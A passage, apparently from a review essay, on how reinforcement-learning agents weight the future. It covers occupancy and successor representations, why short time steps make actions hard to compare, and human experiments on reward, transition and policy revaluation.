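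Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, go further and predict the state exactly n steps ahead for any chosen n. The distribution n + 1 steps from now is the distribution n steps from the next state, so temporal-difference learning still works without a discount in the prediction itself. The user can then weight the different horizons exponentially or in any other way. Across 100 tasks, the method's average success was 14% higher than the next-best method's (roughly 43% against 38%). But in a giant maze with a humanoid robot, the method succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 46% for one that used the recorded trajectories directly. Chung and colleagues trained their agent with a reward from the start and still had to set γ, at 0.999, to calculate values.

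An agent needs some way of weighting the future before it can compare policies, so someone still has to choose γ, even if they postpone the choice. If the discount varies by state and action, temporal-difference learning can estimate the corresponding occupancies by using Γ(s,a) in place of γ in the target, but someone has to supply Γ first, and Pitis hoped to avoid asking for those numbers. An agent can learn from experience where it will go and when, but not how much its owner cares about later visits. Pitis's proposal therefore depends on people stating occupancies that already include their own discounting, whereas these systems calculate occupancies from recorded behaviour and a weighting the designer chose.

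## Does occupancy still help when an agent must choose actions at short time steps?

The occupancies of a fixed policy, measured in seconds, approach a limit as the time step shrinks. This doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn them from very short steps or use them to choose an action. A robot that acts a hundred times per second has to compare the futures that follow from different actions lasting a hundredth of a second each, and those futures are almost the same.

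### Why short actions look alike

Suppose a robot is two seconds away from a workbench where it will earn a reward of 1 per second forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 per second. If it sets off at once, its discounted total is 7.69. If it first waits one step of δ seconds, the reward starts δ seconds later, so the total is multiplied by 0.9 to the power δ.

| Step length | Set off now | Wait one step, then set off | Gap | Gap divided by step length |
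|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.69 | 6.92 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 0.1 s | 7.69 | 7.61 | 0.081 | 0.806 |
| 0.01 s | 7.69 | 7.68 | 0.008 | 0.810 |

As the steps get shorter, the total stays the same but the gap between the two actions shrinks. If the robot's estimates are off by up to 0.05, it will always rank the two actions correctly with one-second steps, but with steps of a hundredth of a second its ranking is little better than a guess. One wrong choice lowers the total by only 0.008, but the robot makes a hundred choices per second. If it waits on half of them, it takes four seconds to arrive and its total falls to 6.23.

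The same thing happens whenever value changes smoothly. The value of taking action a for one step and then following the policy is usually written Q(s,a) (this Q has nothing to do with the earlier matrix of rates). If r(s,a) is the reward per second, then

Q(s,a) = δ r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Over a short step, γ is about 1 − ρδ, and the expected value of the next state is about V(s) + δG(s,a), where G(s,a) is the rate at which the action changes the agent's value. Multiplying out and dropping terms in δ² gives

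Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δ [ r(s,a) + G(s,a) − ρV(s) ]

Everything that depends on the action is multiplied by δ. The bracketed term is the advantage rate, which is how much better or worse per second the action is than following the policy. For the robot, setting off has an advantage rate of 0, because that is the policy's own action. Waiting earns nothing and brings the robot no closer, so its advantage rate is −ρV = −0.81.

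### Occupancy after a first action

To choose actions with the successor representation, an agent uses the version of M that has separate entries for each first action. *AKF-SR* (2022) shows that multiplying these entries by the rewards gives Q(s,a). The entries therefore have the same defect as Q(s,a).

The table shows this, because the workbench gives a reward of 1 per second and the robot's values therefore equal its discounted seconds at the workbench. Waiting for a hundredth of a second lowers this occupancy from 7.69 to 7.68. Counting in steps doesn't help, because waiting one step then lowers occupancy by 0.81 visits at every step length, while the total grows from 8.1 visits with one-second steps to 769 with steps of a hundredth of a second.

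One part of the occupancy does differ sharply between actions. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) counts visits to state-action pairs, starting with the current pair, which is different for each action. But that first visit lasts only one step, so its weight in seconds is δ, and it vanishes with the rest of the gap between actions as δ shrinks.

### Learning the advantage per second

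Tallec and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this problem in deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q(s,a) and picks the action with the highest estimate. They proved that in deterministic systems that change smoothly, Q(s,a) differs from V(s) by an amount proportional to δ. They credited the observation to Leemon Baird, who made it informally in 1994. Baird proposed learning the advantage rate instead, but tested this on only one simple control problem.

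Deep Advantage Updating has one network for V and another for the advantage rate A, and combines them as Q = V + δA. It constrains the advantage of the action the policy selects to be zero. Without this constraint, the networks could lower V by any amount c and raise A by c/δ without changing Q, and for small δ the increase in A could be enormous.

The learning rates also have to change. Each update divides the prediction error by the time step δ and multiplies it by a learning rate. Tallec and colleagues prove that this learning rate must shrink in proportion to δ. If it shrinks faster, the networks end up not learning. If it shrinks more slowly, their parameters can diverge in an arbitrarily short physical time.

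They compared their method with two standard ones, DQN and DDPG, on five simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. Time steps ranged from 0.05 down to 0.0005 seconds across the tasks. All methods used a converted γ, so short-sightedness can't explain any failures. The new method was fairly robust on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". DDPG got worse with shorter steps on the ant and on a running "cheetah", and became more erratic on the pendulum. The new method's results on the cheetah also varied with the step, perhaps because the cheetah can settle into moving on its head or its back, which makes value jump between nearby states. Results on the fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, were too noisy to interpret.

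The same method should work for occupancy. An agent could store how much each second of an action changes each state's occupancy (−0.81 for the workbench when waiting) and multiply these changes by the states' rewards. It would also have to add any reward for the action itself. Tallec and colleagues apply the method only to values, so their experiments don't test it for occupancy.

### Holding an action for longer

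Some methods avoid action values and adjust the policy directly. In a basic policy-gradient method, the agent acts with some randomness, observes its total reward and makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to that total. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, show that short steps cause trouble here too. For a trial that lasts T seconds, the variance of the estimated adjustment is at least

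Tc / (δσ²)

Here σ² is the smallest variance of the random noise in the agent's actions, and c is a lower bound on how much the total reward varies when that noise is held fixed. The bound grows as δ shrinks because the agent makes T/δ decisions, each with independent noise, and the method multiplies the summed effects of that noise by a total reward that is also noisy. Shortening the steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 seconds raises the bound a hundredfold. Standard ways of reducing variance help, but Park and colleagues expect the problem to remain if the amount of data per update stays the same.

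Park and colleagues' remedy is to repeat actions. Earlier methods let the agent choose an action and how long to hold it, but the agent then can't react to anything unexpected until that time is up. Park and colleagues' agent instead chooses an action and a "safe region" around its present state, and repeats the action until it leaves that region. In one of their examples, an alarm goes off at a random moment and the agent has to respond almost immediately. An agent that fixes durations in advance has to make them all extremely short, which brings back the exploding variance. With safe regions, the alarm ends the repetition because it changes the agent's state enough to take it out of the region.

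Park and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robots with time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds. Performance mostly didn't depend on step length, and was often best at the shortest steps. Their method did better overall than Deep Advantage Updating, and at the shortest steps it needed about 17.6 times fewer decisions. It also beat the fixed-duration method on most tasks with random pushes or noisy actions. But it needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is hard to define for camera images.

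Holding an action for longer also helps when the agent uses occupancy. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) combines the successor representation with a choice of how many times to repeat an action. If the agent measures the repetition in seconds, the gap between actions no longer vanishes at short time steps. Waiting for a full second reduces the robot's time at the workbench by 0.77 discounted seconds, whether that second is one step or a hundred.

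### Learning from snapshots of a noisy system

Several papers from 2026 study systems that drift while random noise pushes them around, and that the agent observes only every δ seconds. Noise makes short steps harder because the drift over a short step is proportional to δ, but the typical random movement is proportional to √δ. If both are 1 over one second, then over a hundredth of a second the drift is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, points out that over short steps the squared error used in temporal-difference learning mostly measures the noise.

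Nguyen's agent holds V fixed while it estimates the advantage rate from the change in value over each step, then moves V a little in the direction of the best advantage rate, and repeats. The usual rule, which sets V to the highest action value, would change almost nothing at short steps. Nguyen proves that the alternating updates converge to the optimal values under certain conditions. In control tasks with irregular time steps, each run with 12 random seeds, the method did better than both earlier continuous-time methods and standard ones. It also made a 21% profit in a trading task, nearly double the next-best method's, although one quarter of trading is weak evidence.

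In *Continuous-time reinforcement learning*, a purely theoretical paper, Mou (2026) also estimates V and the advantage rate separately, by repeated regressions. The second regression, for V, penalises errors in V's slope as well as its level, because the slope determines which direction is worth moving in. Mou proves that if noise affects the state in every direction, learning is about as hard as ordinary regression with the same kinds of functions, apart from an error proportional to √δ.

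A single function can do both jobs. Zhu (2026), in *PhiBE-Q-Learning*, defines a new kind of action value that doesn't collapse into V. In the notation used here, it is

V(s) + (advantage rate of a in s) / ρ

For the robot, setting off is worth 7.69 and waiting is worth 7.69 − 0.81/0.105 ≈ 0, whatever the step length. Dividing by ρ treats the advantage as though it lasted for the whole effective horizon of 1/ρ seconds, so it does not become negligible next to the total as steps get shorter. Zhu proves that an idealised version with unlimited data converges, and tests the limited-data version in simulation.

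The method learns from the changes between snapshots without first modeling the motion in between, which snapshots can't fully determine. For example, a wheel that turns exactly once between snapshots looks the same as one that stands still.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, use Zhu's function to improve a policy repeatedly from one fixed dataset. Discrete steps of length δ cause an error proportional to δ, and they also bound the additional loss from having only n transitions. With a fixed discount rate, their bound on the sampling error in the action values is proportional to 1/√(nδ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Steps ten times shorter therefore need about ten times as many transitions for the same bound.

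This trade-off showed up in their experiments. In a test problem where the best policy scores 2, they tried steps from 0.0001 to 1 time units. With 10,000 transitions, the best results came at a step of 0.3. With 2,000 transitions, the average loss was 0.003 at a step of 0.02 but 0.817 at 0.0001. A policy that maximised only immediate reward lost 0.011, so it did better than the agent did at the shortest steps.

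Yao and colleagues also trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart from snapshots about 0.12 seconds apart. When the controllers acted at that same interval, a standard discrete-time method kept the pole up for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the new method. When they acted a hundred times as often, the standard method averaged 3.2 seconds and the new method 8.9, out of a maximum of about 12. The new method did best at ten times the original frequency, averaging 9.4 seconds, but 52% of its trials still failed.

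Occupancy has a second role in choosing actions, because it determines how much each advantage rate matters. Hernandez, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data*, prove that, apart from a term that rewards randomness, the gain from switching to a new policy is

Σ (discounted seconds in each state under the new policy) × (average advantage rate of the new policy's actions there)

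The advantage rates are measured against the old policy. For the robot that waits on half its steps, the sum over every point along its route is −1.46, which equals 6.23 − 7.69. The advantage rate shows which action is better in a state, and occupancy determines how much that state contributes to the sum. Hernandez and colleagues use this formula to improve policies and prove that an idealised version converges exponentially fast. They also demonstrate their algorithms on a simple control problem and a simulated wheeled robot.

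### More steps for information to cross

Short steps also slow down learning when the policy is fixed, because one-step temporal-difference learning carries information back only one step per update. Suppose the robot starts with the correct value for the workbench and a value of zero for every point in the corridor. With a learning rate of 1, its first trip corrects only the value of the last point before the workbench, its second trip corrects the one before that, and so on.

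| Step length | Steps in one trip | Trips until the start has the right value | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.01 s | 200 | 200 | 40,000 |

The robot spends 4 seconds in the corridor in the first case and 400 seconds in the last to learn the same thing. The occupancy of the workbench spreads back in the same way.

Eligibility traces can fix this, because they also correct the states visited earlier in the trip. If the trace decays only through γ, the robot gets every value in the corridor right on its first arrival. Many traces also have their own decay factor, which needs converting to the step length just as γ does. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a factor of 0.9 per second gives the start of the corridor about 80% of its correction on the first arrival, while 0.9 per step gives it less than a billionth.

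A trace that covers a fixed number of seconds also helps with noise, because drift and noise then add up over the same length of time however short the steps are. But the correction reflects everything the agent did in those seconds, which can mislead an agent learning about a different policy. Source traces would reach all the relevant states at once, but the agent has to learn them first, and one-step learning of M has the same delay.

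### Comparing plans instead of moments

The gap vanishes because the actions being compared are very brief, so plans that last aren't affected. At any step length, a policy of going to the workbench gives the robot 7.69 discounted seconds there, and a policy of staying put gives it none. An agent that has stored occupancies for several policies can therefore choose one reliably and follow it for a second or two. The gap vanishes again if the agent uses the same occupancies to pick a new action every hundredth of a second.

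For elicitation, this means asking people about whole plans. Someone might have a view on how much time a robot should spend at the workbench, but nobody can say whether a delay of a hundredth of a second should leave 7.69 or 7.68 discounted seconds there. To turn people's answers into a fast controller, an engineer would still need advantage rates. The engineer can calculate these from the occupancies and rewards if they have a model of how each action moves the robot. Otherwise, the robot has to learn them from experience.

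## What did the 2017 experiments show about stored multi-step predictions in people?

Pitis's third reason for asking people about occupancies was that people seem to store such predictions already. Momennejad and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments published in 2017. People can't report a successor matrix, so the researchers looked for the mistakes that someone relying on one would make.

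### How a revaluation test works

Suppose you watch two short sequences of pictures. Picture A1 leads to A2 and then to A3, which gives a reward of 10. Picture B1 leads to B2 and then to B3, which gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, starting at A1 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and starting at B1 is worth 0.81.

The sequences then change, but you see them only from the middle onwards, so A1 and B1 never reappear. In reward revaluation, the payments swap, so A3 now pays 1 and B3 pays 10. In transition revaluation, the links swap, so A2 now leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. Either way, B1 is now worth 8.1 and A1 is worth 0.81. Finally, you say which of the two starting pictures you prefer.

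A model-free learner still prefers A1 after either change, because it hasn't revisited A1 and B1 to relearn their values. A model-based learner recalculates the values from the new payments or links and prefers B1 in both cases.

A learner with a successor representation has stored an occupancy of 0.81 for A3 when starting from A1, and 0 for B3. If the payments swap, it multiplies 0.81 by the new payment of 1 and gets the right value for A1. If the links swap, it corrects the row of M for A2 but not the row for A1, because it never revisits A1. It therefore still values A1 at 8.1, even though it has just seen that A2 no longer leads to A3.

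| Learner | Values of A1 and B1 after the payments swap | Values of A1 and B1 after the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |
| Successor representation | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Model-free | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |

The method goes back to Tolman's maze experiments with rodents. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally treated both kinds of revaluation as measures of model-based learning. But most of the evidence came from tests that changed the reward, and a stored M is enough to pass those. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) points out that failures can reveal which earlier calculations someone is reusing, so they can be more informative than successes.

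### The first experiment: sequences of pictures

The first experiment used the three-step design just described. Each participant played 20 games: eight in which the payments swapped, eight in which the links swapped and four control games in which nothing changed. The games came in random order, and each used six pictures of faces, scenes or objects.

Participants had no control over the sequences. They classified each picture as a face, a scene or an object, which let the researchers check that they were paying attention. After every five pictures, they said which of the two middle pictures they preferred. The learning phase ended once they had chosen the better one three times, or after 20 pictures. The relearning phase followed the same rules but always began with a middle picture. Participants rated their preference between the two starting pictures after the learning phase and again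 at the end. The revaluation score was the shift in preference towards the starting picture that had become the better one.

Momennejad and colleagues recruited 69 people. Four did not learn the task in the time available, and the researchers excluded seven more who classified fewer than 80% of the pictures correctly, which left 58. Their mean revaluation scores were:

| Change | Mean score |
|---|---|
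| Payments swapped | 0.52 |
| Links swapped | 0.45 |
| No change | 0.03 |

The difference between the first two scores is statistically significant (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01) but small. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the rounded means, runs from 0.02 to 0.12. With the control score subtracted from both, participants adapted to swapped links 86% as much as to swapped payments. People who relied only on a stored M wouldn't have adapted to swapped links at all.

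Participants also took longer to give their final preference after the links had swapped than after the payments had (t(57) = 2.08), and they were slower in both cases than in the control. They adapted better as they played more games, but there was no sign that practice changed the gap between the two kinds of revaluation.

### A planner who learns links slowly

The main rival explanation is that people plan with a one-step model but update its rewards faster than its transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a 2026 replication, simulated such a learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

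With those rates, the learner in the picture example would adjust more fully to new payments than to new links. After it sees each new payment three times, its payment estimates have moved 99.9% of the way to the new amounts, and its values are 8.09 for B1 and 0.82 for A1. After it sees each new link three times, its link estimates have moved only 66% of the way. It still gives A2 a 34% chance of leading to A3, so its values are 5.60 for B1 and 3.31 for A1. B1 has the higher value in both cases, but by a smaller margin after the links swap. This resembles the results of the first experiment, although the learner has no stored occupancies.

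Participants took about as long to learn which middle picture was better after the links swapped as after the payments swapped, which counts against this explanation. But someone can pick the better middle picture before being fully sure of the new link, so this check could miss a modest difference in learning speed.

### The second experiment: rooms in a castle

The second experiment added a condition meant to rule out the slow-transition planner. Participants also chose their own route, whereas in the first experiment they had only watched.

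The researchers recruited 115 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 27 who hadn't learned the best choices by the end of training in every game, which left 88. Participants moved a figure through the rooms of a castle and earned a bonus that depended on the rewards they collected. From the entrance, they could go to one of two middle rooms, here called left and right. The left room led to final rooms X and Y, and the right room led to Y and Z. At first, Z had the largest reward, so the best first move was right.

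Each participant played four games, one for each condition. The 39 training trials began in various rooms. The relearning phase had nine trials, none of which began at the entrance. Participants then made a single test choice from the entrance.

| Condition | What participants learned in the second phase | Best first move afterwards | First move based on a stored M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | X, already the better choice from the left room, now has the largest reward | Left | Left |
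| Transition revaluation | Z is now accessible only from the left room | Left | Right |
| Policy revaluation | X, previously the worst room, now has the largest reward | Left | Right |
| Control | Z has an even larger reward | Right | Right |

An example with made-up rewards shows why policy revaluation is difficult for someone with a stored M. Suppose the reward is 1 at X, 5 at Y and 10 at Z. During training, a participant learns to continue from the left room to Y, so the stored prediction for going left includes a visit to Y and none to X. The reward at X then rises to 20. Under the stored prediction, going left is still worth 5 and going right is worth 10, so the participant goes right and misses the 20. A planner would realise that X is now the better choice in the left room. In the reward condition, by contrast, X would start at 5 and Y at 1, so the stored prediction would already include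 a visit to X, and the value of going left would automatically increase when the reward at X rose to 20.

Policy revaluation changes only a reward, so a planner who is slow to learn new transitions should find it as easy as reward revaluation. If people rely partly on a stored M, they should find policy revaluation about as hard as transition revaluation.

The results matched the second prediction. Compared with a reward change, the odds that a participant switched to the left room were 0.45 times as high after a transition change (Wald Z = −2.85) and 0.52 times as high after a policy change (Z = −2.61). All three kinds of change produced far more switching than the control. If half the participants had switched after a transition change, the equivalent rates would be 69% after a reward change, 53% after a policy change and 9% in the control.

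The policy and transition conditions did not differ significantly (Z = 0.56), but this doesn't prove that they are equally hard. The odds of switching after a policy change could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9 times the odds after a transition change (95% confidence interval). Each person also made only one test choice per condition, so the experiment provides little information about individuals.

The policy revaluation result rules out slow learning of transitions as the only explanation, but it doesn't rule out a combination of two weaknesses. Someone might learn new transitions slowly and also assume, when planning from the entrance, that they would make their usual choice in the left room. Slow learning would make them do worse in the transition condition, and the assumption would make them do worse in the policy condition, even without a stored M. The argument for a stored M is that it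 explains both results with one mechanism.

### Why the researchers favoured a mixture

Momennejad and colleagues proposed that a mixture of planning and a successor representation explains these results. A planner that has learned about every change should adapt equally well to all of them, while a learner that relies on M alone should not adapt to transition or policy changes. The researchers compared a model-based learner, a successor-representation learner and a weighted average of the two, and only the average reproduced the pattern in both experiments.

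For the first experiment, this is weak support. The mixture has two adjustable numbers, the overall size of the preference ratings and the weight on planning. All three models predict a score of zero in the control games, which leaves only two averages to match, and the mixture can match both almost exactly. A ratio of 0.45 to 0.52 would put the weight on planning at about 87%.

The second experiment was a harder test of the mixture, which again had two adjustable numbers (the weight and a rate of random choices) but now had to match switching rates in four conditions. The mixture also predicts equal switching after transition and policy changes, whatever the weight, and the two observed rates were close.

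Some of the planning in the mixture could involve looking only one step ahead. In the first experiment, participants relearned the value of the middle pictures directly. They could then get the right answer after any of the changes by remembering that A1 leads to A2 and looking up the new value of A2. This shortcut can't explain the results of the second experiment. After reward and policy changes, relearning trials began only in the final rooms, so participants couldn't update a stored value for the left room by visiting it. The shortcut would therefore work best after transition changes, but participants did best after reward changes.

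The experiments also tested a simpler kind of prediction than the one Pitis wants to elicit. The picture sequences were short and always ended, so the researchers set γ to 1 in their models of the first experiment. Each entry of M was then 1 if a picture would appear and 0 if it wouldn't. Participants' choices suggest that they remembered which ending went with which start. The experiments didn't test whether people store discounted amounts of time, such as 7.01 steps at a workbench.

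Momennejad and colleagues describe the weighted average as a rough stand-in for interactions between several systems. People might start with the answer from M and correct it by planning when they notice that the transitions have changed. The slower responses after the links swapped fit this idea, although conflict between old and new memories might also explain them. People might instead update M before the final question by replaying remembered steps. The data couldn't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers suggested brain imaging as one way to do so.

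### Three ways to keep M up to date

Russek and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Momennejad's, worked out what such mechanisms would predict and compared three algorithms that obtain M in different ways.

SR-TD is Dayan's original version, which learns only from the steps the agent actually takes, as in the picture example.

SR-MB stores the one-step transitions and recalculates M from them before each decision. It therefore adapts to a new transition anywhere in the environment. But it calculates M for the policy the agent has followed so far, so it can't predict that a new reward will change what the agent does later. Russek and colleagues built in this limitation because they assumed that the brain predicts future states before attaching rewards to them, so the rewards can't influence which states it predicts.

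SR-Dyna stores occupancies for pairs of states and actions, and updates them between decisions by replaying remembered steps. It is named after Sutton's Dyna, which updates values in the same way. At each replayed step, SR-Dyna assumes the agent will next take the action that looks best under the current rewards, so replay can also correct the occupancies for a change of policy.

Russek and colleagues tested these algorithms in simulated mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. In the detour task, the agent explored, then made five trips to a reward. A wall then blocked its route, and the agent learned about the wall by trying to step through it 40 times from the adjacent square. When SR-TD returned to the start, it still chose the blocked route, because its predictions for the squares along the way hadn't changed. SR-MB chose the detour.

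In the policy task, the agent learned to reach a reward of 10 from two starting points. It was then placed at a different location, where it found a reward of 20. From the original start, SR-MB still headed for the reward of 10, while SR-Dyna headed for the reward of 20 after replaying 10,000 remembered steps.

| Algorithm | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
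| SR-TD | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna with stored values, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dyna with stored values, too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failures of SR-TD and SR-MB follow from what each algorithm stores. Russek and colleagues checked a wide range of settings and found none that corrected these failures.

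In the castle experiment, people adapted partially, and to a similar degree, after transition and policy changes. SR-MB alone doesn't predict this, because it should adapt fully to transition changes and not at all to policy changes. SR-Dyna could produce partial adaptation if people replay some of the steps they remember, but too few to adapt fully. In the picture example, suppose the links have swapped and the learner has already corrected the rows of M for A2 and B2. It then replays the steps from A1 to A2 and from B1 to B2 once each, with a learning rate of 0.5. The row for A1 moves halfway to its new target, so A3 and B3 both have an occupancy of 0.405 from A1. The same happens for B1, so both starts are now worth 4.46. After a second replay, B1 is worth 6.28 and A1 is worth 2.63. People could therefore give the wrong answer, no clear answer or the right answer, depending on how much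 they replayed.

Earlier evidence about detours was surprisingly weak. Russek and colleagues describe the results of Tolman and Honzik's original rat experiment as quite mixed. In several later studies, animals took the shortest alternative route, but they had discovered the barrier on a trip from the usual start. That trip could have taught them that the earlier parts of the route no longer led to the goal, which is enough for SR-TD to find the detour. The evidence against SR-TD was clearer in humans. Simon and Daw, for example, had people navigate a maze whose layout kept changing, and SR-TD fitted their choices poorly compared with ordinary model-based learning.

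The algorithms also predict different effects of rest and distraction. If people rely on SR-Dyna, a shorter rest or a distracting task before the final choice should make transition and policy revaluation worse but leave reward revaluation intact. If they replay experience to update stored values directly, all three should get worse. If they plan at the moment of choice, revaluation should get worse when they are distracted during the choice rather than before it.

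Russek and colleagues cite some evidence that distraction at the moment of choice doesn't affect reward revaluation, which fits SR-Dyna. They also cite a study in which extra time before a decision helped people with a task much like policy revaluation, which fits replay of either kind. Momennejad and colleagues didn't vary the opportunity for replay in either of their experiments. To tell the explanations apart, Russek and colleagues proposed combining such manipulations with all three kinds of revaluation.

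## Have later experiments confirmed that people store such predictions?

In October 2026, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reported a much larger version of the castle experiment. Musial and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tested 520 people online. They confirmed the main finding of 2017, that people adapt better to distant changes in rewards than to distant changes in transitions. They also found a result that an ordinary successor representation can't explain.

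### Searching ten rooms for cash

Each participant explored five environments, one per condition, each with ten rooms in five stages. Participants chose between two doors in the starting room and two more in the next room, which gave four possible routes. After that, each room offered only one action. Half the participants searched apartments for hidden cash, and the other half looked for their favourite drink in bars. Within each setting, half were high-risk drinkers and half were low-risk according to a standard questionnaire, making four groups of 130.

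Participants began with 24 trips from the starting room. On the first four, only one door was open at each choice, so everyone took every route once. They then made nine shorter trips from the third-stage rooms, which showed them what had changed. Finally, they made five test trips from the starting room without seeing what they earned. The researchers excluded 92 people who hadn't settled on the best route in every environment by the end of the first phase.

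Four of the five conditions were reward revaluation, transition revaluation, policy revaluation and a control. In the fifth, goal-state revaluation, a new reward appeared in a previously empty room on the way to a small reward.

The first analyses covered the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched apartments. Their odds of switching to the new best route were about 1,190 times higher after a reward change than after a transition change. This ratio is extreme partly because the analysis allows for large differences between people, and it doesn't translate directly into success rates. After a transition change, they switched to the new best route about as rarely as they wrongly abandoned the old one in the control condition. People in the 2017 study, by contrast, had adapted to transition changes nearly as well as to reward changes.

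People may still have learned something from the new transitions. The odds ratio between the transition and control conditions was 1.3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 23. Across all 520 participants, the odds were 16 times higher after a transition change than in the control, though still far below those after a reward change.

### The surprise: policy revaluation

These 130 people did about as well after policy changes as after reward changes. An ordinary successor representation predicts they would fail after policy changes, because the new reward was on a route they rarely took. In the castle experiment, people had indeed found policy changes harder than reward changes.

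Participants took the worst route only about 1% of the time during learning, and those who took it more often weren't better at policy revaluation. This suggests that their success didn't come from exploring that route often enough to store some occupancy for it. Musial and colleagues also simulated an ordinary successor-representation learner with 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor. None reproduced both the participants' success after policy changes and how reliably they had learned the original route.

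The researchers then looked for other explanations. They favour the idea that people store occupancies for a random policy, which picks each available door with equal probability. In the made-up castle example from the last section, the rewards are 1 at X, 5 at Y and 10 at Z. The left room leads to X and Y, and the right room leads to Y and Z. Under a random policy, going left gives half a visit each to X and Y, and going right gives half a visit each to Y and Z. Without discounting, left is worth 3 and right is worth 7.5. If the reward at X rises to 20, left is worth 12.5, and the participant correctly goes left.

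If the links between rooms change, random-policy occupancies become outdated just as ordinary ones do. They therefore predict success after reward and policy changes and failure after transition changes:

| | Reward change | Transition change | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Ordinary successor representation | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| Random-policy successor representation | Adapts | Fails | Adapts |
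| Planner that learns transitions slowly | Adapts | Adapts partly | Adapts |
| People in the castle, 2017 | Best | Worse | Worse |
| Low-risk drinkers in apartments, 2026 | Good | Similar to control | Good |

The drawback of this flexibility is that a random policy weights bad options as much as good ones. If the left room led to rewards of 20 and 0 and the right room to 11 and 11, the rooms' values would be 10 and 11, so the participant would go right, although they could have earned 20 by going left.

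In the simulations, the learner records one-step transitions during the four forced trips. It then calculates M once, assuming that it will choose at random, and doesn't change M until the shorter trips begin. A "reduced" version keeps only the columns of M for a few important states. Someone using this version might represent their workplace only by how often they expect to get from there to the bar, leaving out the subway and their home. Shimomura and colleagues had earlier proposed that a reduced representation that stops updating could be a mechanism of addiction.

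The best-fitting reduced version kept four columns, one for each of the three rooms in the stage where rewards appeared during learning and one for the final room. The researchers chose these details after seeing their original models fail, so the random-policy account still needs a test on new data.

### A close contest with the slow planner

The main alternative explanation is again that people plan, but learn rewards faster than transitions. People's difficulty with policy changes in the castle experiment counted against this explanation, but in 2026 people handled such changes easily, so that argument no longer applies.

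Musial and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises adjustable parameters and is lower for better models. For the low-risk drinkers in apartments, the average BIC was 141.3 for the reduced random-policy model and 148.3 for the planner. Adding a model-free component to the random-policy model lowered its average to 129.3.

Most of the gap between 141.3 and 148.3 comes from the penalty for extra parameters. Each participant made 250 choices that counted towards the fit, so each extra parameter adds ln 250, or about 5.5, to the score, and the planner has one more parameter than the random-policy model. Across all 520 participants, with a model-free component in both models, the random-policy model scored 125.8 and the planner 130.9. That gap is smaller than the penalty, so the planner matched people's choices very slightly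 better before the penalty was added. The random-policy model is simpler, but these scores are little evidence that it describes people better.

In simulations of the fitted models' choices, the random-policy versions came closer to people's poor performance after transition changes. That supports the account, but the experiment did not directly check whether participants had learned the new transitions. The shorter trips involved no choices that could show this, since each room had only one action. In the 2017 picture experiment, by contrast, participants had to show that they knew which middle picture was now better. It also seems plausible that people notice unexpected cash more readily than a new order of rooms.

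Response times also hint that people store such predictions. The low-risk drinkers in apartments took 529 milliseconds on average to respond after transition changes, 576 after reward changes and 596 after policy changes. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner would have to simulate the routes in every condition, so it shouldn't be faster after transition changes. A learner with stored occupancies has an easy choice in that condition, because neither the rewards nor its predictions from the starting room have changed.

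In the 2017 study, participants were slower after the links swapped. The two results may be compatible. Most people in the 2017 study adapted to the new links, and correcting a stored answer could take time, whereas most people in the apartment experiment kept to the old route. But anyone who hadn't noticed the change would also respond quickly, whatever they had stored.

### Less flexibility in the bar

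The researchers found no difference between the groups in how much they relied on a successor representation, though they had expected high-risk drinkers to rely on it more, especially in bars. The setting affected both groups. In apartments, the odds of success were 73 times higher after reward changes than after transition changes, but in bars they were only 8.6 times higher. In the fitted models, the weight on the random-policy representation fell from 0.69 in apartments to 0.63 in bars, and the weight on model-free values rose accordingly.

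Participants learned the original routes equally well in both settings and made no more errors in the control condition, so inattention is an unlikely cause. Musial and colleagues speculate that people who drink have learned not to trust their mental maps in places where they drink. All the participants had drinking experience, so the study can't test this. But the results suggest that similar people may rely on stored predictions to different degrees in different places.

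### Do stored predictions follow past choices?

*Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025) found evidence in a separate experiment that people's predictions do depend on their own past choices. In the experiment, 100 people chose between two islands and then between two merchant boats at the chosen island. Each boat had its own probability of giving treasure, which changed from time to time. Between these trips, one of the four boats visited the participant at home and revealed whether it had treasure. A visit gave information about the boat without involving the island, so a purely model-free learner couldn't use it to choose the next island.

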